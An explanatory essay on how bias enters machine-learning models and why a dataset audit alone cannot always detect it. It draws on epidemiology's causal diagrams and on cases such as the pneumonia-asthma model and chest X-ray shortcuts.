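# Structural sources of learned bias: what dataset audits can and cannot find

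## What a dataset audit examines and what it means for a model to learn a bias

A dataset audit examines a single dataset, usually one used to train a machine-learning model, for anything that could make the model work worse for some groups of people than for others. Many AI researchers regard careful inspection of the data as the main remedy for biased models, and European law will soon require something close to it for certain uses. How much inspection can achieve depends on how the bias arose, and people who argue about "biased data" often have different processes in mind.

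### Learning from records

Most of the models at issue come from supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples that already include the answer. For example, a hospital that wants to estimate which people have heart disease might train a model on several years of medical records. The inputs are the facts in each record that a doctor would know at a visit, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient complained of chest pain. The label, which the model has to predict, is whether a doctor diagnosed heart disease within the following year.

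The hospital's engineers then split the records. The larger part is the training set, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions on those records are close to the labels. The engineers keep the rest as a held-out test set, to check the model on patients whose records were not used in training. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a loan-approval example in which data on 1,000 people is split into 600 examples for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. Because the test set comes from the same records as the training set, it has the same faults. If the hospital's doctors tend to miss heart disease in women, the test labels will contain those errors too, and a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will score well.

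What the model ends up estimating is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is the case:

P(recorded diagnosis | inputs, person is in the hospital's records)

What the hospital wants is something else:

P(heart disease | inputs), among the people on whom it will use the model

The target quantity is what a model is meant to estimate in the population where it will be used. For the hospital, this is disease in its future patients, but its data contain recorded diagnoses of past patients. Suresh and Guttag point out that the people a model is used on may not resemble the people in its data.

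### Three meanings of bias

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average differs from the true value. The *Introduction* to an online textbook on fairness and machine learning gives an example that involves no social group: Amazon's delivery estimates might consistently be a few hours too early. Epidemiologists use the word in much the same way. Shenson, Sheares and Fearce (2025), in *What Should Health Professions Students Learn About Data Bias?*, define bias as systematic error, which, unlike random error, a larger sample does not reduce.

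In debates about AI, "bias" more often means that a model's errors differ between groups. A model can be right on average while overestimating the risk for men and underestimating it for women.

Bias also has an everyday meaning, prejudice, which is an attitude of people or institutions. Prejudice can produce the other two kinds of bias, as when doctors take women's pain less seriously and so diagnose them less often. But unequal outcomes also arise without it. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classrooms in alphabetical order in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons, even though the list of names contained no error to correct.

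From here on, learned bias means a systematic gap between a model's estimates and the target quantity, and mostly a gap that differs between groups. This is the statistical definition of bias with a comparison between groups added, and it applies only once someone has specified the target. The hospital's model, for example, could be unbiased as a forecast of who will receive a diagnosis but badly biased as a forecast of who is ill. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a typology of 30 kinds of bias, likewise argues that bias has meaning only relative to a stated goal or reference.

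A model can match its target quantity exactly and still do harm, because the target was a poor choice or because injustice produced the true rates. These problems are serious, but this definition doesn't count them as learned bias.

### What auditors do with a dataset

The simplest check is to count how many people in the records belong to each group, such as women or people over 75. Small numbers matter because models generally improve with more examples. Even a sample drawn evenly from the population contains fewer members of a minority, as the *Introduction* notes, and the model will perform worse for them if their inputs relate to the outcome differently than the majority's do.

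Auditors also compare label rates. Suppose 12% of the men in the records and 7% of the women have a diagnosis of heart disease. Auditors can't tell from these percentages alone whether the women have less heart disease or doctors miss it more often in women.

An auditor also checks whether missing values are concentrated in one group, for instance because one district's clinic rarely orders a blood test.

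An audit can also check for inputs that reveal group membership. Deleting the column for race or sex seldom removes the information, because other columns are correlated with it. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. An auditor can test for such correlations by trying to predict the group from the remaining columns. It is less clear what to do if the prediction succeeds. The *Introduction* gives the example of the age at which someone started programming, which is correlated with gender but is also a real indicator of fitness for a programming job.

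When people assign the labels, as radiologists do when they read scans, auditors check how often different labelers agree on the same item. Low agreement suggests that the labels are unreliable, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems, because the labelers may all miss the same things.

Finally, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting every dataset with a datasheet like the ones that accompany electronic components. The datasheet's questions cover why the creators made the dataset, which subpopulations it identifies, whether it is a sample and how they drew it, what information is missing and why, and how they cleaned and labelled the data. Many of these questions can't be answered from the dataset's rows, so someone who knows how the data came about has to write the answers down. A good datasheet therefore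 adds information that a strict dataset audit, with one dataset as its only input, would lack. Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet does not prove a dataset's composition or demonstrate construct validity, which means that a recorded variable measures what it stands for.

Practice has lagged well behind the proposal. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against a list of facts that users ought to have. Very few pages supplied more than half. While 95% described tasks people had already used the data for, only 39% described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, and 19% gave the collection period. Some of the missing facts may appear in papers elsewhere, since the study covered only download pages. Still, the pages were least complete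 on the history of the data, which an auditor needs when they suspect a skewed sample or a bad label.

Two other kinds of audit are easy to confuse with an audit of the dataset. An audit of the model feeds test cases to the finished system and compares its errors across groups; it needs no access to the training data at all. An audit of deployment follows what people do with the output. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) keeps datasets, models and contexts of use apart in this way, and cites judges in Kentucky who overrode recommendations to grant bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. No inspection of the training data would have turned that up. (How many biases the dataset checks themselves catch is an empirical question, which researchers can study by planting biases on purpose.)

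### The case for inspecting the data

In June 2020, a picture circulated online of Barack Obama turned into a white man by a tool for sharpening blurred photographs. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson, who quotes the exchange, says this view is popular among AI researchers. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) lists biased training data and biased programmers as the two leading theories of algorithmic bias.

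There is a good argument behind "bias in, bias out". A learning algorithm has no built-in assumptions about women or Black patients. It fits whatever regularities its examples contain, so if its output is skewed, the examples are the likely source. People can open the file of examples, count them and compare them, and a file is easier to change than a profession or a society. On this view, the phrase is encouraging, because if people examine the data carefully enough and repair it, the output will be corrected too.

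The best-known success of dataset audits came in face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined IJB-A and Adience, two collections of face photographs that researchers used as standard benchmarks for comparing systems. Neither had skin-type labels, so one of the two authors assigned them by eye, using one image per person and a six-point scale from dermatology. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A and 7.4% in Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, with a dermatologist deciding the final skin-type labels. They used this set to test three commercial gender classifiers.

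| Classifier | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Differences in photo quality between the parliaments could have explained some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where pose and lighting were most consistent, and found the same pattern. Companies trained on richer collections of faces, with IBM drawing partly on Bollywood films. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, the models then did better on darker faces, which seemed to support the diagnosis.

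*Gender Shades* was in large part an audit of models, although it is the most famous vindication of inspecting the data. Buolamwini and Gebru counted faces in public benchmarks and tested the companies' finished products. They never saw the training data, because the companies did not disclose it. The conclusion about the training sets was therefore an inference, though a plausible one that the products' later improvement supports.

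The view also combines two claims, that the bias entered through the data and that a person who looks at the data can see it. Both seem right for face photographs, because missing faces can be counted once someone decides which faces to count. But bias can enter through the data without being visible there. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack model misses too many cases in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés and scores women low. He also adds more women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. Counting the men and women in the data would have helped her find the problem, but not him.

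*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses a classic economic model of discrimination to show that an algorithm trained on the results of discriminatory selection need not inherit the discrimination, and can even favour the group that suffered it.

Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 10* sets it out, providers of high-risk AI systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases. They must also consider where the data came from and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, neither of which they can learn from the records alone. These duties were postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes, and apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

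### Seven things that "biased data" can mean

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. They instead offer a list of biases, which had five entries in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an early version. The 2021 paper added learning bias and deployment bias.

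| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to harmful output | Word representations learned from a decade's texts carry that decade's stereotypes |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few examples of some people | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
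| Measurement bias | An input or label stands in poorly for the real thing, or differently across groups | Arrests stand in for crime where police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | General tools misread the tweets of gang-involved youth in Chicago, for instance taking song lyrics for threats |
| Learning bias | A choice in training widens gaps between groups | Shrinking a model to save space costs accuracy on rarer kinds of example |
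| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | Face benchmarks with few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Courts use scores for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Only the first three concern how the training data came about, and of those, counting is suited to finding just representation bias. Historical bias is partly outside learned bias, since a model that correctly describes an unjust world does not deviate from its target. Measurement bias is fully a form of learned bias, but a dataset that has it can still look tidy.

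The list follows the stages in which developers build a system, which helps in deciding whom to ask. It is less helpful than tracing causes for deciding whether a given bias would be visible in the data.

### How to read a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Leaving out the arrow between two variables is also an assumption, namely that neither directly affects the other. Epidemiologists use these diagrams to sort biases into confounding, selection and measurement error according to how the arrows are arranged.

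The point of the exercise is to work out which variables will be associated in the data, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. Two variables are associated if one causes the other, directly or through a chain of steps. They are also associated if something else causes both. Shenson and colleagues give the textbook example of heavy coffee drinkers, who get cancer of the pancreas more often than other people:

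coffee drinking ← smoking → cancer of the pancreas

Coffee does not cause the cancer in this example. Heavy coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke, and smoking raises the risk of the cancer. Smoking is a common cause of both, which produces an association between them. If an analyst restricts the data to people who have never smoked, the association disappears, because coffee drinkers in that group get the cancer no more often than anyone else. The analyst can do this only if somebody recorded who smoked.

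Restricting the data does the opposite when the arrows point inward. A variable that two others cause is a collider:

heart disease → appears in the hospital's records ← broken bone

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 have heart disease and 100 have a broken bone. The two conditions are unrelated, so 10 people have both, and the rate of heart disease is 10% among people with and without a broken bone. Everyone with either condition goes to the hospital, as do 81 of the 810 people with neither. The hospital's records therefore cover 271 people. Of the 100 with a broken bone, 10 have heart disease, which is 10%. Of the 171 without one, 90 have heart disease, which is 53%. The rate is higher in the second group because people without a broken bone are in the records only if they came in for another reason, and heart disease is a common one.

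A model trained on these records will associate a broken bone with a healthy heart. The model is correct for the hospital's own patients as long as people keep coming to the hospital for the same reasons. If the hospital uses it to screen the whole town, the model will estimate a 53% risk for everyone without a fracture, when the true risk is 10%. All 271 rows are accurate and complete in both cases, but the file leaves out the 729 people whose records would reveal the error.

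## How epidemiology classifies bias by its causal structure

In 1946 Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients, as heart disease and broken bones did in the hypothetical town. Epidemiologists have since named many similar distortions, including volunteer bias, healthy-worker bias and nonresponse bias. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) drew these as causal diagrams in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* and found that most had the same shape.

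Hernán and colleagues wanted to know whether an exposure, such as a drug or a habit, affects an outcome, such as a disease. They call an association between the two biased if it differs from the exposure's actual effect. They use "confounding" for bias from a shared cause and "selection bias" for bias from restricting the data to some values of a common effect. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, later classified recording errors by their causal structure too.

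### The three structures

People who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers carry matches:

carrying matches ← smoking → lung cancer

This is confounding, as with the coffee drinkers: taking away someone's matches would not change their risk.

Selection bias has the arrows the other way round. Suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease and are otherwise unrelated:

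gene variant → heart disease ← smoking

Researchers who study only heart patients will find more smokers among those without the variant, for the same reason as in the hospital's records. The same thing happens if they recruit people who take a drug prescribed for heart disease. This kind of bias can arise even in a randomised trial, because people drop out after the researchers assign the treatments.

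Measurement bias needs a diagram with separate points for the truth and the record:

true statin use → recorded statin use ← everything else that affects the record

The harm from measurement error depends partly on how the errors in the exposure and the outcome arise. The errors are dependent if they have a common source, and differential if the true value of the exposure or outcome affects the error in the other. Hernán and Cole illustrate the combinations with studies of whether statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, damage the liver or, in one case, are linked to dementia. Records of statin use may be wrong because a doctor forgets to write down a prescription or a patient never takes the pills.

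| | Nondifferential | Differential |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Clerks make haphazard mistakes when entering data | Doctors check the livers of statin users more closely and so find more damage; people with dementia forget which drugs they took |
| Dependent | In a phone interview, people with poor memories misreport both their drugs and their illnesses | Both problems at once |

*Writing a discussion section*, a guide for epidemiologists, warns that measurement errors can strengthen an association, for example if lung cancer patients over-report symptoms of depression because they want care. Researchers often assume that such errors only weaken associations. According to Hernán and Cole, even independent, nondifferential errors can reverse a trend. They also note that a causal diagram shows the structure of a bias but not its size.

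The example of doctors who watch statin users more closely is the most instructive one for the hospital's heart disease model. If doctors investigate chest pain more thoroughly in men, sex affects the recorded diagnosis separately from the disease itself, which produces differential error in the label.

The names vary between fields. In a summary for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Hernán notes that economists often use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call confounding. He also cites later work on selection bias that arises without a collider when a treatment has an effect. Bulbulia (2024) argues in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* that some biases from studying too narrow a population have the same formal structure as measurement error.

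Sometimes the distinction between confounding and selection bias makes no difference to the analysis. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of exercise and heart disease that includes only firefighters. A taste for physical activity makes people more likely both to exercise and to become firefighters. Their parents' income affects whether they become firefighters and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Exercise and heart disease share no cause in this example, so there is no confounding, but studying only firefighters introduces selection bias. The remedy is to compare firefighters whose parents had similar incomes, just as it would be if parents' income were a confounder. Still, researchers who understand the structure before they collect the data will know to ask about parents' income.

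### Do the categories apply to prediction?

A hospital that wants to find people with heart disease may not need to know what causes it. Hernán and Robins write in *Causal Inference* (2024) that confounding does not apply to pure prediction, since there is no treatment whose effect could be confounded. A previous hospital stay may help predict heart failure, they say, but nobody would stop admitting patients to prevent it. Similarly, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can use the fact that they carry matches to predict disease, because smokers are more likely to carry them.

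Correcting for confounding can make predictions worse. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) tried to predict which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000, sometimes with a different mix of ages from the training group. In one version, they first removed from the inputs whatever age could explain, as an analyst might to correct for confounding. This made predictions worse in every combination they tried, including those in which the age mix changed. Their explanation, illustrated with simulated patients, is that removing the effect of age can also remove the information that separates the two outcomes.

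The objection is correct about the population that supplied the data, where matches predict lung cancer whether or not they cause it. But suppose smokers switch to lighters, and the people who still carry matches are mostly campers. The old association will now mislead the doctor, who needs the probability of lung cancer given matches among the people who come in now. The diagram shows that this probability depends on smokers' habit of carrying matches, which could change.

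So the categories can apply to prediction once someone states the target quantity and the population in which the model will be used. The question is then whether the learned association departs from that target, rather than from a causal effect. Hernán and Robins seem to accept something like this. On the same pages of *Causal Inference*, they warn that opaque algorithms may do badly in new settings because they rely on local, often noncausal, features that are absent there. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach*, a 2019 blog post, makes the more general point that problems of measurement, selection and confounding all return once the predictions concern people outside the sample.

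Which associations still hold in a new setting depends partly on the direction of the causal arrows. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) considers what happens when a model moves to a place with a different mix of patients, such as from a hospital to a family doctor's practice. It distinguishes three cases.

When the inputs cause the outcome, the learned probabilities can remain valid in a new place even if the inputs are distributed differently there. For example, if a model predicts future heart attacks from smoking and blood pressure, the new place may have more smokers, but the risk for a given smoker can stay the same.

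If the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease causes a shadow on a scan, a different mix of people means a different share who are ill. Suppose the shadow appears in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, 90% of those with a shadow have the disease. In a family practice where one patient in ten is ill, only 50% do. The disease looks the same in both places, but a model trained on the clinic's patients will overestimate the risk in the family practice.

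If a third variable Z causes both the input X and the outcome Y, and nothing else connects them, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | Z = z) × P(Z = z | X), summed over the values z

The input helps predict the outcome only because it indicates the value of Z. In the matches example, Z is smoking, so the learned probability stays correct only while matches remain equally good evidence of smoking and smoking remains equally dangerous.

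*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) tested the difference on simulated lung cancer data. One model used every available input, and another left out lung volume, a collider whose inclusion distorted the estimated effects of smoking and nutrition. The model with every input was slightly more accurate on new data from the same kind of observational study. The restricted model was better at predicting outcomes in a simulated randomised trial, where the usual links between people's habits no longer held, so a test set from the original source would have favoured the wrong model for the trial.

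However, *Feature salience* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining models, points out that a confounded association may carry over well to other groups of people if the shared cause affects both variables through stable biology.

Selection can also skew a sample without harming prediction in some cases. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates tumour size from a CT scan, whose brightness also depends on the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard poor images, the range of images changes, but the relation between a given image and tumour size stays the same. If patients who received a low dose are less likely to be in the data, the sample is again skewed, but the relation also changes, because a given brightness now implies a different tumour size.

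Errors in the inputs are often less serious for a predictor than for a study of causes. The hospital's model uses recorded blood pressure both in training and in practice, so a faulty gauge does no harm as long as the hospital keeps using it the same way. Consistency doesn't make errors in the label harmless, because the hospital wants to predict the disease, not the diagnosis.

In epidemiology, a shared cause that the analyst ignores is a reason to distrust the estimated effect. In prediction, it is only a reason to ask whether the association will hold elsewhere, since the same causal structure may be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The classification is therefore better for listing what could go wrong with a model than for deciding whether something has. This distinction between estimating effects and predicting is less clear when people will use the prediction to choose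 a treatment, because the target is then partly causal.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.) But another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

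Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule was nevertheless a true description of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died:

asthma → intensive care → survival

The project's members decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have removed this one rule from a readable model, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was roughly as accurate as the best opaque models. It too associated asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see this on a graph and correct it.

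People usually describe the case as confounding by treatment, but the diagram above has no shared cause. Intensive care is a mediator, a step on the way from asthma to survival. As a forecast of who would die under the hospitals' usual care, the model had nothing wrong with it. The trouble is that the project wanted to decide who could safely stay at home, so the target quantity was

P(death if treated at home | inputs)

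while the records contained

P(death under the care the patient actually received | inputs)

Confounding appears once one asks about the effect of the care. The seriousness of a patient's condition affects both where doctors send them and whether they die:

intensive care ← severity → death

Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. In a comparison of all patients, it makes intensive care look more dangerous than it is. The problem is worse among people with asthma, because if nearly all of them went to intensive care, there were hardly any asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with.

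Someone who inspected one hospital's records could easily have found the pattern. If 11% of patients without asthma died and 6% of those with it did, a simple table would show the difference, and a column for intensive care would suggest the reason. But an inspector who didn't know that asthma makes pneumonia worse would have no reason to distrust the table. The death rate among similar asthma patients who stay at home also matters, and the records don't contain it. Adding more patients wouldn't help if doctors treated them the same way.

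The accuracy figures were internal, meaning the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients. An external test, on data from elsewhere, is the usual way to catch models that depend on local practices, but it might well have missed this problem. If doctors at the other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the model would have passed there too.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

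External tests revealed much more in a study of chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used about 158,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then compared the networks' performance on held-out images from the same source with their performance on images from elsewhere.

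| Training images | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The pooled model did very well on its own test set but scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, hardly better than the models trained at a single hospital. Most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, and a network trained to identify an image's source was right more than 99.9% of the time. It could use cues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray.

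image features such as markers ← hospital → pneumonia label

Roughly nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about one in five of the images without it. Because of this imbalance, Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, while ignoring the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

They also tested the cause by drawing subsets of the images in which the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or a tenfold difference. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test set. With a tenfold difference, its score rose on the internal test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates inflated the internal score, since the researchers changed little else.

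The internal score of 0.931 was misleading, but the result doesn't show that pooling was a mistake. The pooled model scored higher in Indiana than either of the others, although Indiana had few pneumonia cases and the estimates there were imprecise.

An inspector with only Mount Sinai's data could not have found the link between hospital and pneumonia, and a model trained on that data could not have learned it, because every image came from the same hospital. The inspector could have found a smaller version of the problem inside the hospital, where pneumonia was more common on the wards (about 41%) than in the emergency department (about 33%) and a network could distinguish ward images from emergency ones. The models trained at one hospital also did worse at the other, but measuring that difference required data from both.

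The inspector's job is much easier with the pooled data. A table of pneumonia rates by hospital shows the difference, provided someone recorded which hospital each image came from. Without that record, the inspector could still look for clusters of similar images but would have to guess what they meant. Combining data from several hospitals, a common remedy for unrepresentative data, created the shortcut and also made it detectable.

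Differences between the patients may not explain the whole gap between 34% and 1%. Different programs extracted the hospitals' labels from radiologists' reports, so some of the gap could come from labelling. In that case, measurement bias contributed to what looks like confounding by site.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers repeated the problem in a more extreme form. Many trained models on X-rays of people with Covid-19 from one public collection and X-rays of people without it from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on such data. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other sources. Using techniques that highlight or alter the parts of an image that affect a model's output, they found that the models had relied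 partly on text markers, the edges of the images and the position of patients' shoulders.

Here the source of each image predicted its label perfectly, and anyone who read the dataset's description could have seen this. Looking at the images one at a time would have been less useful, since each was a real X-ray with a plausible label.

It is tempting to call this confounding by source, and the source does affect both the look of the images and the chance of a positive label. Yet the association exists only because of what the researchers chose to include:

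disease → included in the dataset ← source

The images of ill people came from one collection and those of healthy people from the other, so an image's inclusion depended on both disease and source. This is selection bias by Hernán and colleagues' definition. As with the firefighters, the label matters less than the remedy it suggests, which here is to collect images of ill and healthy people from the same places.

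### A version for medical images

Epidemiology's categories describe how an association arises, but they don't say which groups of people it affects. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, developed a classification that starts with the group. They consider models that diagnose disease from medical scans. A disease causes visible changes in the scan, and it also leads to a label, such as a confirmed diagnosis. A group characteristic such as age, sex or location affects other features of the scan:

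label ← disease → signs of disease in the scan

group → other features of the scan

If nothing else connects the two lines, the features in the second line are of no use for predicting the label once the model has seen the signs of disease. Jones and colleagues call this the "no-bias" criterion. In symbols, with Y for the label, D for the signs of disease and G for the group's features, it is

P(Y | D, G) = P(Y | D), among the people in the dataset

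An additional path from the group to the disease, to its signs or to the label violates the criterion. Even a perfectly trained model will then use information about the group. They call these three cases disparities of prevalence, presentation and annotation. For each, they give one example in which the model should use the difference and one in which it should not.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | The model should use it | The model should not use it |
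|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the disease rates recorded for different races |
| Presentation | How the disease looks in the scan | Breast density makes breast cancer look different in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
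| Annotation | How people or programs assign the label | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | A program that labels X-rays from written reports reads English better than Spanish |

Jones and colleagues suggest deciding which column a difference belongs in by imagining an unbiased setting in which people will use the model and asking whether the difference would still be there. This is similar to the idea of a target quantity, but not quite the same. If access to skin clinics remains unequal, a model trained on past patients may be accurate for the patients who come. By the definition of learned bias used here, it would be biased only if the hospital intended it for everyone, including people who can't get an appointment. Jones and colleagues would still object to it on ethical grounds.

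The "no-bias" criterion is also stricter than its name suggests. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a dataset that reflects this fails the criterion, even though a model trained on it need not have any learned bias.

The families overlap with epidemiology's structures but don't match them one to one. An annotation disparity is differential measurement error in the label. The other two can come from a direct effect of the group or from selection. In the skin clinic example, people enter the data only if they have access to a clinic, so selection bias produces a prevalence disparity. The pooled X-rays also fit if we treat the hospital as the group, because pneumonia was more common in one hospital's images and markers in the images revealed the hospital.

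Presentation disparities have no obvious counterpart among the three structures and are probably the most useful addition. A disease can be equally common in two groups and correctly labelled in both, yet look different on a scan. Jones and colleagues point out that it may then be harder to detect in one group for biological reasons, so a gap in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is at fault.

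The distinction affects which remedy is appropriate. When a difference in prevalence is unfair, they consider it reasonable to rebalance the training examples or stop the model from using group information. Doing the same with age and Alzheimer's disease would discard a real risk factor. Unfair differences in presentation may require better data, and those in annotation may require new labels from people who all follow the same rules.

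This classification is mainly limited to cases in which the disease causes both the label and the signs in the scan. Each example has only one extra path, while real datasets can have several. Using the classification also requires knowledge that the data may not contain. For example, one question in the framework is whether similar people in different groups receive different labels. To answer it, an inspector has to know which people are similar in their actual disease, but the label is often the only record of the disease. Jones and colleagues say that in each of their pairs, the data alone would not reveal which example one was looking at.

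## Why different causes can produce the same dataset

The problem that Jones and colleagues describe in medical images also arises with many other datasets. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The verdict of a dataset audit depends only on the dataset.
2. Whether a model has a learned bias depends on the target quantity.
3. Processes with different target quantities can produce the same dataset.
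4. Therefore, no audit of that dataset alone can always tell whether a model trained on it has a learned bias.

### Three worlds with the same records

Suppose a hospital's file has one row per person and two columns, the person's group and whether a doctor marked them as ill. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 200 marked ill in group A and 100 in group B. A model trained on this file will estimate a risk of 20% for group A and 10% for group B.

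The hospital wants to know what share of each group is actually ill. Its records for group A are complete and correct, but the records for group B could have come about in any of three ways:

| World | People in group B | Actually ill | How the records arose | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is healthier | 1,000 | 100 | Doctors examined everyone and made no mistakes | 10% |
| Missed diagnoses | 1,000 | 200 | Doctors missed half of the people who were ill | 20% |
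| Missing patients | 1,250 | 250 | The records include 40% of the ill and 90% of the healthy | 20% |

In the scenario with missing patients, the file includes 100 of group B's 250 ill people (40%) and 900 of its 1,000 healthy people (90%). It again has 1,000 rows for group B, with 100 people marked ill. The model's estimate of 10% is correct only if group B is healthier than group A. Otherwise, it is half the true risk, and the model wrongly treats people in group A as twice as likely to be ill.

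In every case, an auditor will find groups of equal size, no missing values and label rates of 20% and 10%, but the hospital would need different remedies. If doctors missed diagnoses, the hospital could re-examine the 900 people in group B whom they marked healthy and find 100 who are ill. If patients are missing, re-examining those 900 would find no one who is ill, because the other 150 ill people aren't in the file.

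The example doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers. If doctors never mark a healthy person as ill, then

share marked ill = true share ill × share of ill people diagnosed

The file shows only that the product is 0.10, which could be 0.20 × 0.50 or 0.40 × 0.25. The equation for missing patients uses odds, meaning the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy people:

odds in the file = true odds × (share of the ill included ÷ share of the healthy included)

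Here 100/900 = 250/1,000 × 0.40/0.90. With suitable inclusion rates, any true risk above 0% and below 100% would fit. Some of these possibilities are far-fetched. A true risk of 90%, for example, would require doctors to miss eight out of nine ill people. Bounds and sensitivity analysis use such limits, but they require someone to know what doctors are likely to miss, and the file doesn't contain that information.

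### How well the premises hold

An audit's verdict depends only on the dataset, because the dataset is by definition its only input. This is true however elaborate the audit is. If the audit involves chance, each verdict has the same probability in all three worlds.

Training a model on the dataset as part of the audit doesn't add information. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a paper on models that outline objects in images, audits human annotations by looking for where a model's predictions disagree with them. The audit underestimates severe bias when the model has learned the faulty annotations, because it then agrees with them. Without independently checked annotations, disagreement can also mean that the model is wrong or the image is difficult.

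Auditors can, however, use background knowledge as external evidence, meaning information that is not in the audited dataset. For example, an auditor who knows from medical research that the disease is equally common in both groups could rule out the possibility that group B is healthier.

The premise about target quantities also holds, but the choice of target matters. If an audit is concerned only with forecasting whom the same doctors will mark as ill, among people who enter the records in the same way, then 10% is correct in all three worlds and the argument does not apply.

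The errors also depend on the model's inputs. If they don't reveal who belongs to which group, the model will estimate 15% for everyone, since 300 of the 2,000 people are marked ill. If group B is healthier, this is too high for B and too low for group A. In the other two worlds, it is five percentage points too low for both groups, so the gap in error between them disappears.

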